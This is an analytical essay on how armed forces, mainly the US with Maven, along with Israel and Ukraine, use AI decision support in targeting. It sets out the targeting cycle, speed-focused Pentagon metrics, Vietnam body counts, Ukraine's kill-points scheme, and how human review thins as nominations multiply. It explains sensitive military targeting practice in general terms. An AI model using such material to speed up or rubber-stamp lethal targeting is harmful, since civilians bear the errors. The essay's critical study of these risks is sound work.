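# How military organisations shape the use of AI in decisions to use force

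## How does a military choose a target, and where does AI enter?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapon and for what purpose. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders carry it out, and for most of its history they have done so by hand, with maps, folders and meetings. Several armed forces now give part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States used it in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, Israel has used it in Gaza, and Ukraine has used it in its war with Russia. In each case, software finds, sorts or ranks possible targets, and a person formally decides whether to attack them.

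A decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers analyses, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing autonomous weapons. *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, argues that this focus is too narrow, since the most controversial military AI of recent years has been decision support. Israel's systems in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender, produce lists of possible targets, and people decide on the strikes.

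Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" implies that the software helps the person using it. Sometimes it may replace that person's judgement instead. Which of these happens depends largely on the organisation using the software. One headquarters might spend a week checking a ranked list of buildings, while another might launch an airstrike within an hour of receiving the same list.

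### The law and the orders

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, applies throughout. *Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026) lists the duty of distinction among the law's first principles. Under this duty, an attacker may aim only at military targets. A building that normally serves civilians becomes a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A museum full of soldiers can be a military objective, but it may stop being one when they leave, so a judgement that was correct when it was made can later become wrong.

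Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. For example, they might strike a factory at night, when the workers have gone home. They must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. The remaining main duty, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry would fail that test. Most real cases are harder, and somebody has to judge them because no formula converts civilian deaths into units of military advantage.

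Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority a force may fight, and they often permit less than the law does. A local commander may therefore lack the authority to order a lawful attack. US forces, for example, refer a proposed strike to the defence secretary or the president when the expected civilian harm exceeds a limit for the region.

### One building, from aim to assessment

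In the invented example used here, the enemy may be storing missile parts in a two-storey warehouse on the edge of a town. The steps below follow the US targeting cycle. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) gives the alliance a common doctrine for the same work, so the US is not alone in having a formal process of this sort.

The cycle starts before anyone has looked at the warehouse. A joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the land, sea and air units in an operation, receives political aims and turns them into military ones. In this example, the military aim is to cut the enemy's missile launches within two weeks. At this stage the commander reads intelligence assessments and plans. The resulting orders also set which kinds of target come first, what counts as an adequate identification, and who may approve what.

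Analysts then list what the enemy's missile force needs to operate: launchers, fuel, crews, roads, command posts and storage. They look for the parts whose loss would weaken it most. When they look at storage, they consider the warehouse. One analyst has satellite images of it, a few intercepted calls and an old database entry. She nominates it, which means she proposes that her military consider it for attack, and opens an electronic folder for its location, its function and the evidence.

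The next step is vetting, which is optional in the US process. Intelligence agencies outside the commander's staff compare the folder with their own information and report whether the building is what the analyst believes it to be. Commanders ask for vetting when a mistake seems likely or when soldiers and civilians may share a site. The rationale is that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and leave less time for the risky cases. Commanders do not have to accept the agencies' conclusions.

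A validation board or similar body then asks whether destroying the warehouse would serve the commander's aim and whether the law and the rules of engagement would allow it. Advised by a military lawyer, the members look at the folder and the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. Few of them will have seen the raw intelligence, so their legal conclusion depends on the analyst's account of what the building is. If the warehouse passes, it joins the list of valid targets, perhaps with a restriction such as a ban on cluster munitions.

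The force then has to decide how to hit the building. Specialists called weaponeers enter its size, construction and hardness into a model, along with the height and angle from which a bomb would fall, and the model estimates the probability of damage. Other staff, who are specially trained and certified, estimate how many civilians the strike might kill or injure, based on the layout of the site, the neighbouring buildings and assumptions about who is there at what hour. The size of the bomb affects this estimate, and a high estimate can rule out a larger bomb.

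The warehouse reaches the commander for approval only at this point, as one line in a prioritised draft list, with a short brief that staff have condensed from the folder. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), puts the number of targets in US air planning at hundreds per cycle. The commander can approve, reject or change the list, or delegate the decision.

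Planners at an air base turn the approved line into a mission, and a crew receives coordinates, a time and a weapon. Before the strike, staff are supposed to confirm that the target is at the planned location and still matters. Afterwards, analysts compare new images with old ones, estimate the damage to the warehouse and its surroundings, and recommend whether to strike again. A first estimate of physical damage comes quickly, but it may take weeks to establish whether missile launches have fallen. The commander uses the answer when setting the next aims.

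### Targets that appear without warning

The warehouse is a deliberate target because staff knew of it in advance and scheduled the attack. If a missile launcher drives out of its gates at noon, it is a dynamic target, which the force takes on during operations already under way. An officer watching live video has to fix its position, identify it, keep it in view, choose a weapon, check the restrictions and get approval before the launcher disappears into a tunnel. The legal duties are the same for both targets, and the standard of intelligence is nominally the same, though staff may know far less about the launcher. If one aircraft carries both the camera and the bomb, its crew can complete nearly all of these steps with a much shorter approval process.

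Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe deliberate air planning as a 72-hour cycle, a legacy of the Vietnam War, in which planners match each target with weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts, refuelling tankers and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the day of flying begins. Dynamic targeting is faster but can strike only a few targets, since commanders hold few aircraft on alert. If forty known buildings became urgent with a day's notice, there would be too few alert aircraft to strike them, and the target list would already have closed. One of the two writers watched this problem exasperate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A general in his position would understandably want software that could redo the plan in minutes.

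### What the software does

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision support systems to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees. Such systems follow fixed rules. For example, one might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same inputs would always give the same range. Newer systems use machine learning to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. They can process images and text for which nobody could write out the rules, but their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

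Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions. It takes in all kinds of data, generates information for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision, shares its data with other headquarters, and connects directly to existing military systems so that nobody has to retype coordinates. Some of these functions go well beyond advice. In the US Army's version of Maven, when a person approves an artillery strike, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the guns.

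Maven is the main American example. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that it began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort through drone footage from the Middle East with computer vision. Its leader, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had served in Afghanistan and despaired of the technology he had there, because bad intelligence was getting both Americans and civilians killed. According to Cullen's review of a book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, Cukor held that AI belonged in war only if humans still made the final targeting decisions and the laws of war applied to it as to any other method. Cullen adds that the team's main goal was to save soldiers' lives and that its members seem to have given much less thought to civilian casualties. This matters because a project's priorities shape what its builders test and improve.

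The data company Palantir developed Project Maven into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and recommends actions. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without great success. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting, with 20 people doing work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top-level US headquarters that each cover a region or a function. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

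Maven has spread quickly since then. The Pentagon counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A memo in March ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's plans. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these users probably never touch a target list, but a tool that one corps was testing six years ago is now in routine use across the US military.

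"AI" in such a system covers several technologies. Image recognition marks things in pictures and video, such as a truck, an aircraft or a change in the terrain. Data fusion combines those detections with radar signals, intercepted communications and other reports into a single picture of the battlefield. Language models read and write text. Maven gained one, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could then generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The US government has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

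Wood and colleagues insist on distinguishing between these technologies, because a criticism of one may not hold for another. In the warehouse example, image recognition might mistake drainpipes for missile tubes. Data fusion might link the warehouse to a phone call from the house next door. A language model might write a fluent summary that omits the doubt in the analyst's notes. An imagery specialist could catch the mistake about the drainpipes but would have no reason to notice the summary's omission.

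Some of the most useful work is routine, such as keeping target lists consistent. US air planners have kept these lists in spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how the copies come to differ. If staff move a building to the no-strike list and a planner is still using yesterday's version, civilians may die. A single current list would remove that danger and would require hardly any AI. The table shows what software can add at each step and what people still have to do.

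| Step | What software can add | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Summaries of intelligence and reports | What the force is trying to achieve |
| Nomination | Detections from imagery; lists of candidates by type and rank | Whether the building is what its label suggests |
| Vetting | Recent images and reports in one place | Whether the key record is recent, and who last checked it |
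| Legal review | One current copy of the target and no-strike lists | Whether the building is a military objective today |
| Civilian harm | Estimates of how many people are inside and of a strike's effects | Whether the expected harm would be excessive |
| Weapon | Suggested units, munitions and routes | Whether the match makes tactical sense; Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do this reliably |
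| Approval | A shared display of targets and options | Whether to attack |
| Strike | Direct transfer of target data and orders | Whether anything has changed since approval |
| Assessment | Review of damage reports and, in Klare's account, a new target list within minutes | Whether the strike served the aim |

### What approval covers

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His statement, which may be accurate, concerns only one row of the table.

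Suppose two headquarters both approve the strike on the warehouse. In the first, the analyst has looked at images from this week, an outside agency has vetted the folder, and the lawyer has sent it back once with a question about the house next door. In the second, the analyst has accepted the software's label, the newest human report is three years old, nobody has asked for vetting, and the warehouse is line 212 of a list that the commander must clear before lunch. A human approves the strike in both cases, so human approval alone doesn't show how carefully the target was checked. The second commander may not know either, because a short brief looks much the same whatever work went into it. An old error can survive every later step unless someone rechecks the intelligence. According to US Central Command's preliminary account, out-of-date intelligence maps led to the February 2026 strike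 on a school in Minab, Iran.

The two headquarters differ partly in tempo, the rate at which a force completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting. If a staff goes from handling ten targets a day to a hundred, each target gets a tenth of the attention unless the staff adds people or saves time elsewhere. According to the Pentagon official whom Harper quotes, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, an average of about 340 a day.

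The rest is largely organisational logic, meaning the goals, rewards, routines and assumptions that make some choices normal in an organisation and discourage others. Suppose the second headquarters reports upward how many targets it strikes each day, and nobody counts the doubtful nominations it sends back. An analyst who delays a folder lowers the number of strikes and gets no credit for it. Even if she is careful and nobody has told her to be careless, she will learn that delaying doubtful folders causes trouble.

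Scholars call an arrangement like this a sociotechnical system, meaning that people, machines, rules and institutions interact to produce the outcome. The Lieber Institute applies this idea to the targeting cycle and lists choices that affect who gets hurt: which features the software uses to classify someone as a fighter, what confidence level that classification requires, what data developers used to train the software, and whether operators can notice when conditions no longer resemble that data. People make most of these choices long before a strike. The commander who approves the warehouse as a target relies on them but may not know what they were.

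Approval is still useful because it gives someone the power to refuse and identifies who made the decision. It is less clear how much responsibility that person can bear. Cullen raises the case of a soldier who fires at a target selected by software, without the information or standing to challenge the selection. She suggests that responsibility might then move up the chain of command, but it is hard to say where it would stop.

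## Why do armed forces want faster decisions, and what do they reward?

Armed forces want faster decisions because some targets can be hit only for a short time. If a missile launcher's crew can fire and reach a tunnel within twenty minutes, a staff that needs thirty to approve a strike will miss it, however good the analysts are. The launcher can then fire again the next day, possibly at a town. Delay can therefore kill civilians too, but nobody will investigate the failure to strike in time.

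Defence leaves even less time. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones fly at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, or three kilometres a minute, and a ballistic missile fired from a few hundred kilometres away arrives within minutes. An air-defence crew facing forty such objects has to work out which are decoys, which are heading for something important, and which it can still reach. There is no time for a validation board to meet. Software that sorts the objects by threat may be the crew's only way to use its interceptors well.

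Commanders also assume that their opponents are buying the same tools. A general might prefer that everyone spent an extra hour on each target, but she can't verify that the other side does, because she can't count software in satellite images as she can missile silos. The safe choice for each side is therefore to prepare for a fast opponent.

Speed can also allow more care. If software finds the right records in one minute instead of sixty, the analyst has 59 more minutes to check them. But her commander decides how she uses that time, and may want her to work on another target instead.

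### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, made the best-known case for speed. In his OODA loop, a pilot observes what is happening, orients himself (works out what it means), decides and acts, then starts again by observing the result. In the popular version, the pilot who completes the loop faster wins. If one pilot needs four seconds for each loop and the other needs six, the slower one keeps reacting to a position his opponent has already left.

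Armed forces now apply the idea to whole headquarters. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) cites a Pentagon plan for a decision cycle faster than the adversary's, and writers in the Chinese army's newspaper who expect AI to automate the loop. Johnson objects that both overlook the strategic consequences of automating the loop. He also argues that popular versions of it neglect orientation, the part Boyd emphasised most. Boyd held that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act", and that it grows out of culture, previous experience and unfolding circumstances.

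In the warehouse example, a camera might show trucks queuing at the gate at dawn. An officer who has spent a year hunting missile crews will probably see a missile unit, while someone from a farming district might see the harvest. Spending an hour finding out what local farmers grow might settle the matter when more pictures of the queue won't, but it would make the loop slower.

Boyd also thought that higher levels of command have a slower rhythm than lower ones, and that the faster levels must work within the slower rhythm for the whole force to stay coherent. A drone crew can complete its loop in minutes, while a government needs weeks to decide whether a campaign is still worth fighting. If it decides to abandon the campaign, it will have gained little from the several hundred more targets that crews destroyed in the meantime.

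Johnson goes further and argues that AI cannot reliably complement human judgement in command, let alone replace it. This claim is less convincing now because he was writing about systems that excelled at narrow tasks. A staff can now ask a language model for rival explanations of the trucks and for the evidence against each, which helps somewhat with orientation. His point about Boyd holds up better, because getting data faster is not enough to understand what they mean.

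Johnson also describes other critics of the loop, who consider it useful for dogfights but nearly empty as a theory of civil war or nuclear crisis. They also complain that nobody could prove it wrong. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy. That seems fair, but an analogy can't establish that the faster headquarters usually wins.

### How a goal becomes a number

The commander in the warehouse example wants missile launches to decrease within two weeks. Her staff can't tell each morning how much the previous day's strikes helped, so they report something they can count, such as the number of targets struck. A general sees the figures and asks why one headquarters struck sixty targets and another struck twenty. The headquarters that struck sixty gets the extra drones and its operations officer gets a good evaluation, so his replacement learns that striking more targets is rewarded.

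Everyone in this example still wants fewer missile launches, but the count of targets attacked arrives daily and affects people's careers, while progress towards the aim is harder to observe. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. A statistic that tracked something well tends to stop doing so once people use it for control. A headquarters can raise its count by attacking the easiest buildings on the list, or by recording one compound as four targets. This is one reason accounts of pressure for more targets in Gaza deserve attention.

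The figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days from the Iran campaign is a count of this kind. It shows that the force worked quickly, but not how many of the targets mattered.

### What the Pentagon decided to measure

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name. He told senior officials and combatant commanders to build an "AI-first" force and, under the heading "Speed Wins", to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Apart from new contract terms for suppliers, most of his instructions concern pace. The table lists the main measures and what depends on them.

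| Measure | What it covers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment velocity and operational cycle time | Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" | Monthly reports to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research |
| Speed and impact | A wider group of AI projects from across the department | A ranking by the Chief Digital and AI Office, with monthly reports to the same two officials |
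| Usage and mission impact | The department's efforts to speed up AI | Most decisions about future money, and about which systems to retire |
| Time from a model's public release to its military use, with a limit of 30 days | AI models from outside suppliers | A primary criterion when the department buys models |
| Meaningful use of AI and autonomy | Exercises and experiments | A review of funding for those that lack it |

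Much of this concerns how quickly software reaches its users, and Hegseth doesn't order anyone to approve strikes faster. But one of the seven projects, Agent Network, covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and he doesn't define "operational cycle time". In such a project, the term could easily come to mean the time from finding a target to hitting it.

Hegseth's most debatable claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He never defines "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what the people responsible for it intend, so he may be accepting some chance that systems will behave in ways nobody wanted. But officials also speak of aligning offices, budgets and requirements. On that much less alarming reading, he is telling them not to wait until everyone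 agrees.

Either way, he doesn't estimate the size of the two risks or distinguish between uses, although the strategy covers both chatbots for three million staff and software for targeting. A chatbot that is deployed early and makes mistakes will waste some staff time. A mistake by a system that identifies which building contains missile parts could lead to an attack on the wrong building, so the same balance of risks probably doesn't hold.

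Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days, instead of long trials. Such experiments are better at revealing that a map loads slowly than that a label is false, because an operator who believes a false label has no reason to report it.

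The memorandum contains no measure of mistaken identifications or of harm to civilians. The word "civilian" occurs once, in a reference to the department's own workforce. The Chief Digital and AI Office could count both kinds of error and harm under "mission impact", and a classified annex may contain more. But the department had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, who would have been the obvious people to design such a measure.

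The department applies the same priority to its purchases. *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026) quotes a separate memorandum on buying weapons: "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle". The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* directs officials to favour equipment that arrives sooner, even if it misses some requirements. Careers are meant to reflect this priority too. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, writes for the Hudson Institute that key programme leaders will serve at least four years, with incentives tied to competition, delivery time and results. His approval is unsurprising, since Palantir supplies fast-moving software, but long terms do have an advantage, because a leader may still be in the job when faults appear.

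One serious argument for the reforms, from a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, is that falling behind is now far more dangerous than overspending or moving faster than the services can absorb, which were the main dangers in buying weapons when the United States had an uncontested lead. But according to the same analysis, the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new equipment works.

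On 5 June, President Trump widened the policy by replacing the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

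That description is right about the emphasis, but Trump also requires the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. He defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. If Hegseth's sentence is read as permission to field badly aligned systems, it is hard to reconcile with the president's later order.

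Trump also makes commanders accountable, but the duties he lists under accountability concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans. He mentions harm to civilians in war only in the opening, as something AI can help minimise. He gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. There is no separate directive on decision support, although a general policy on AI in national security systems, due on the same schedule, could cover it.

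The two memoranda are good evidence of what American leaders want and count, but they do not show that any analyst has checked a folder less carefully as a result. The number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026, as one would expect if officials were rewarding adoption. But the United States also fought an air war against Iran in those months, which would have brought in users anyway.

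### Counting bodies in Vietnam

The Vietnam War is the standard cautionary example of military measurement. American commanders had no front line whose movement could show progress. General William Westmoreland's strategy was attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could replace them, so the number of enemy dead became a measure of progress. Units reported this number up the chain of command, and officers knew that their superiors compared the totals.

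The people who counted the dead stood to gain from a high count. They often had to estimate deaths from artillery or air strikes without seeing the bodies, and they could report a dead villager as a dead guerrilla. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and captured 748 weapons, or about one weapon for every fifteen deaths claimed. Guerrillas hid weapons and carried them away, which explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that the operation had killed thousands of civilians.

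When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the Army generals who had served in Vietnam, a majority said that units often inflated the body count. This is strong evidence that the reporting was unreliable, but it is less clear how many people died because of the count itself. Loose rules on firepower and the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters without uniforms would have led to civilian deaths in any case.

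Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of who was winning, because North Vietnam kept finding replacements and its leaders were willing to go on losing men.

### Points for hits in Ukraine

Ukraine has a far more careful system for counting. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, units film their attacks and upload the videos to DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. Analysts in Kyiv check the footage and award points, which units spend on drones, ground robots and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. According to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The defence ministry publishes rankings of units by points.

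The scheme began as a trial in 2024 and took its present form in August 2025. The first brigade to order through the shop received its drones in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. By August 2026, more than 400 units had ordered equipment worth $1 billion (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). Units that lose drones every day get a large part of their supply through the points.

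Most of the known rates come from officials' public remarks. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports the early rates, and Janes reports later ones from the director of Brave1, the government body that runs the shop.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 |
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, then 6 |
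| Soldier killed or badly wounded, from September 2025 | 12 |
| Soldier captured | Ten times the rate for a kill |
| Drone operator killed, from April 2026 | Twice the rate for an infantryman |
| Jet-powered drone shot down, from December 2026 | Five times the rate for an ordinary Shahed |

These figures may not be exact. The full list is classified, and a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a tank at only 8 points and a drone pilot at 25. The direction of change is still clear enough. At the rates in the table, destroying a tank once earned as many points as killing twenty soldiers, and now earns slightly more than killing three. Officials say they raised the points for killing infantry because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was attacking with small groups on foot.

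The scheme's defenders have a good case, because ministers set the priorities and each unit picks equipment that suits its crews. In Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now studies lessons for his regiment, calls the points "a lifeline" because they buy the specific drones his operators know. Scott Boston of the research organisation RAND adds that manufacturers can learn from the purchases which products soldiers want. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC that the scheme was mainly about good data and "the mathematics of war".

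Some details also show that the designers have considered perverse incentives. Capturing a soldier earns a crew more than killing him. Badly wounding him appears to earn as much as killing him, so a crew gains nothing by returning to kill a wounded man, whom the law protects once he can no longer fight. Video checks make it much harder to report false kills than it was in Vietnam.

The best evidence so far on whether the points have changed what soldiers do is testimony. Zhluktenko says the points are "absolutely" leading soldiers to pursue different targets. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War thinks crews who once attacked whatever was in front of them now have reason to go after barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Fedorov says he can see motivation change when he changes the rates. He has an interest in the scheme's success because he runs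 it, but he also has access to its data.

The rise in published casualty totals does not by itself show that the rewards changed how crews fight. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) reported that competing teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, the month in which the reward for infantry casualties doubled. The Independent noted that this was twice the figure for the previous October. But the number of competing units also rose, from 95 in August to 400 by early November, and more units reporting results would raise the total even without such a change.

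Later figures have the same weakness. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. Ukraine had more and better drones by then. Russia was also sending large numbers of infantry forward, which The Washington Post gives as a reason for that spring's heavy casualties. The points probably contributed to the rise in hits, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

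A better test would follow the same units before and after a change in rates, and compare targets whose rate rose with those whose rate stayed the same. The new rate for jet-powered drones, which the ministry announced on 4 December, would suit such a study. Crews also shoot at ordinary Shaheds, which can serve as the comparison, and Brave1 should have the records.

Evidence that units put points ahead of the aim they were meant to serve is even weaker. The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. One soldier, Dymytro, complained that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some hit vehicles that are already disabled to earn more points. The rates make this possible, since a destroyed tank earns twice as many points as a damaged one. But the second attack isn't always a waste, because Russia can tow a damaged tank away and repair it. Without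 figures, it is impossible to tell whether what Dymytro described is common or limited to a few crews.

The larger worry, as in Vietnam, is that killing more enemy soldiers may not bring victory. In January 2026, President Zelensky set an aim of about 50,000 Russian losses a month, enough to exceed the reinforcements that Russia can send. Westmoreland had a similar hope. Ukraine's count is better, and it faces a uniformed army along a front, so its figures should mean more. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that Russia can't build up reserves while its losses continue at this pace. But he also told The Washington Post that "just killing Russian infantry" will not win the war, and that Ukraine needs to coordinate its drone units better and strike deeper. Officials have since broadened the scheme and can correct a bad rate in it within weeks, but only if they notice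 the problem, which a rising total may hide.

The points may also affect AI directly, by skewing its training data. DELTA has supplied most of the roughly five million labelled battlefield images in Avengers Labs, a platform for training software to recognise targets. If crews upload what earns points, the collection will contain many tanks and soldiers but fewer tractors, ambulances and empty trenches. Software needs examples of these too, to learn what isn't a target. DELTA also takes in live drone video unrelated to claims for points, which may fill the gap if someone has time to label it.

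## What happens to human checking when targets arrive faster?

Software can multiply the number of targets a headquarters nominates without adding anyone to check them. The time available for each target is then a matter of division:

minutes per target = (reviewers × working minutes) ÷ nominations

Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 12,000 minutes. They can spend 120 minutes on each target if 100 are nominated a day, but only 12 if 1,000 are. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm check each target in turn, those 12 minutes leave four for each of them. That is long enough to read a short summary and look at a picture, but probably not to ask another agency who has used a targeted building lately and wait for an answer.

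These are averages, and a sensible staff won't spread its time evenly. A radar station alone in a desert might need only five minutes of review. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are like that, they take 4,500 minutes, which leaves 75 minutes for each of the other 100. But someone has to recognise the hard cases at the start, and a clinic that an old database lists as a barracks will look like an easy case.

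The best argument for the software is that staffs had little time for analysis without it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first leader, as saying that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. On those figures, a reviewer with 120 minutes for a target spent 3.6 of them on analysis. If software did all the gathering, a reviewer with only 12 minutes would spend more than three times as long analysing the target as before. The hypothetical headquarters could take over 3,300 nominations a day before analysis time per target fell below its old level.

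Cukor's percentages are a founder's estimate and may be exaggerated. Gathering data is also partly a check, because an analyst who has to search for a record may notice how old it is. Even so, spending fewer minutes on each target doesn't necessarily make checking worse. The effect depends on which tasks the software speeds up and how many more targets the commander then asks for.

### Ways of handling the queue

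If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the 20 reviewers can complete 400 a day. When 1,000 nominations arrive every day, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 4,200 targets after a week.

The headquarters needs 50 reviewers instead of 20. A rich country can afford to hire them, but training them takes far longer than a week. Smith, a US Air Force major, recounts in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* that his service abolished its career field for targeting officers after the 1991 Gulf War and cut their training. A shortage of trained analysts then hampered image analysis, target development and damage assessment in the 1999 Kosovo war. A force that finds itself short of reviewers in wartime will mostly have to borrow them from elsewhere.

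It could also let the targets wait. At 400 checks a day, the last folder in a queue of 4,200 waits ten and a half days for review. A missile launcher will have gone by then, and a family may have moved into the warehouse. Delay after a strike also causes problems. In Kosovo, Smith writes, slow damage assessment led NATO to attack targets again unnecessarily, while it was using precision weapons so fast that another month might have emptied the American stock.

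The reviewers could save time by checking a sample, giving two hours each to 100 of the 1,000 targets and letting the rest through. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, they will find about five. The commander then has a rough idea of the error rate, though with a sample this small the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. About 45 wrong targets still go forward. A factory can use sampling because it can scrap a bad batch, but a headquarters gets the same benefit only if its commander is willing to stop the whole list.

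In theory, filtering by machine reduces errors by letting reviewers spend more time on doubtful targets. Suppose software flags 200 of the 1,000 targets as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones, and reviewers now have an hour for each flagged target. If they catch all 40 mistakes, only ten wrong targets go forward, but nobody has reviewed those ten. Those ten errors may also share a cause. If the nominating software and the filter both rely on the same incorrect database entry, the filter will not detect the error.

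Some filtering is unavoidable at the start of the process. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to view one day of its images. Software that picks out possible vehicles and buildings lets people look at material that would otherwise go unwatched, but the nominations it produces lengthen the queue for checking. Filters later in the process shorten that queue, so a headquarters that buys only early filters will make its backlog worse.

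A commander can also approve targets in batches. This is reasonable when the same evidence supports every target, as it might for 40 radar sites of identical design. But a commander can easily miss one poorly supported target among 39 well-supported ones and approve it with the rest.

Finally, reviewers can spend less time checking each target. This can happen without an order, because people with a long queue tend to speed up. One Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target in Gaza. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that judgement may become procedural instead of reflective, which fairly describes a four-minute check that ends in approval nearly every time. Checking less is the easiest option for the headquarters, at least at first, because its output rises immediately and any mistakes come to light later,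 if at all.

### Strikes per day and reviews per day

A high rate of strikes doesn't prove that anyone rushed the reviews, because reviewers may have checked the targets long before. US forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If 20 people had reviewed 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day, they would have had 12 minutes for each. But Al-Monitor's *No aborts. Good luck* (2026) reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning". Over a year of 250 such working days, the same 20 people would have had 50 hours for each target.

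The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how such preparation works and how quickly a force can use up the targets it has prepared. According to Smith, American planners had listed 4,000 potential targets by 2002. In early 2003 they held two conferences at which experts reviewed every selected target and refined every aim point, and they drew up a no-strike list of over 1,000 facilities. But the prioritised list held only three days' worth of targets when the war began, and most strikes in the campaign were against dynamic targets. Once a force has used up its prepared targets, it has to review new ones as fast as it strikes them.

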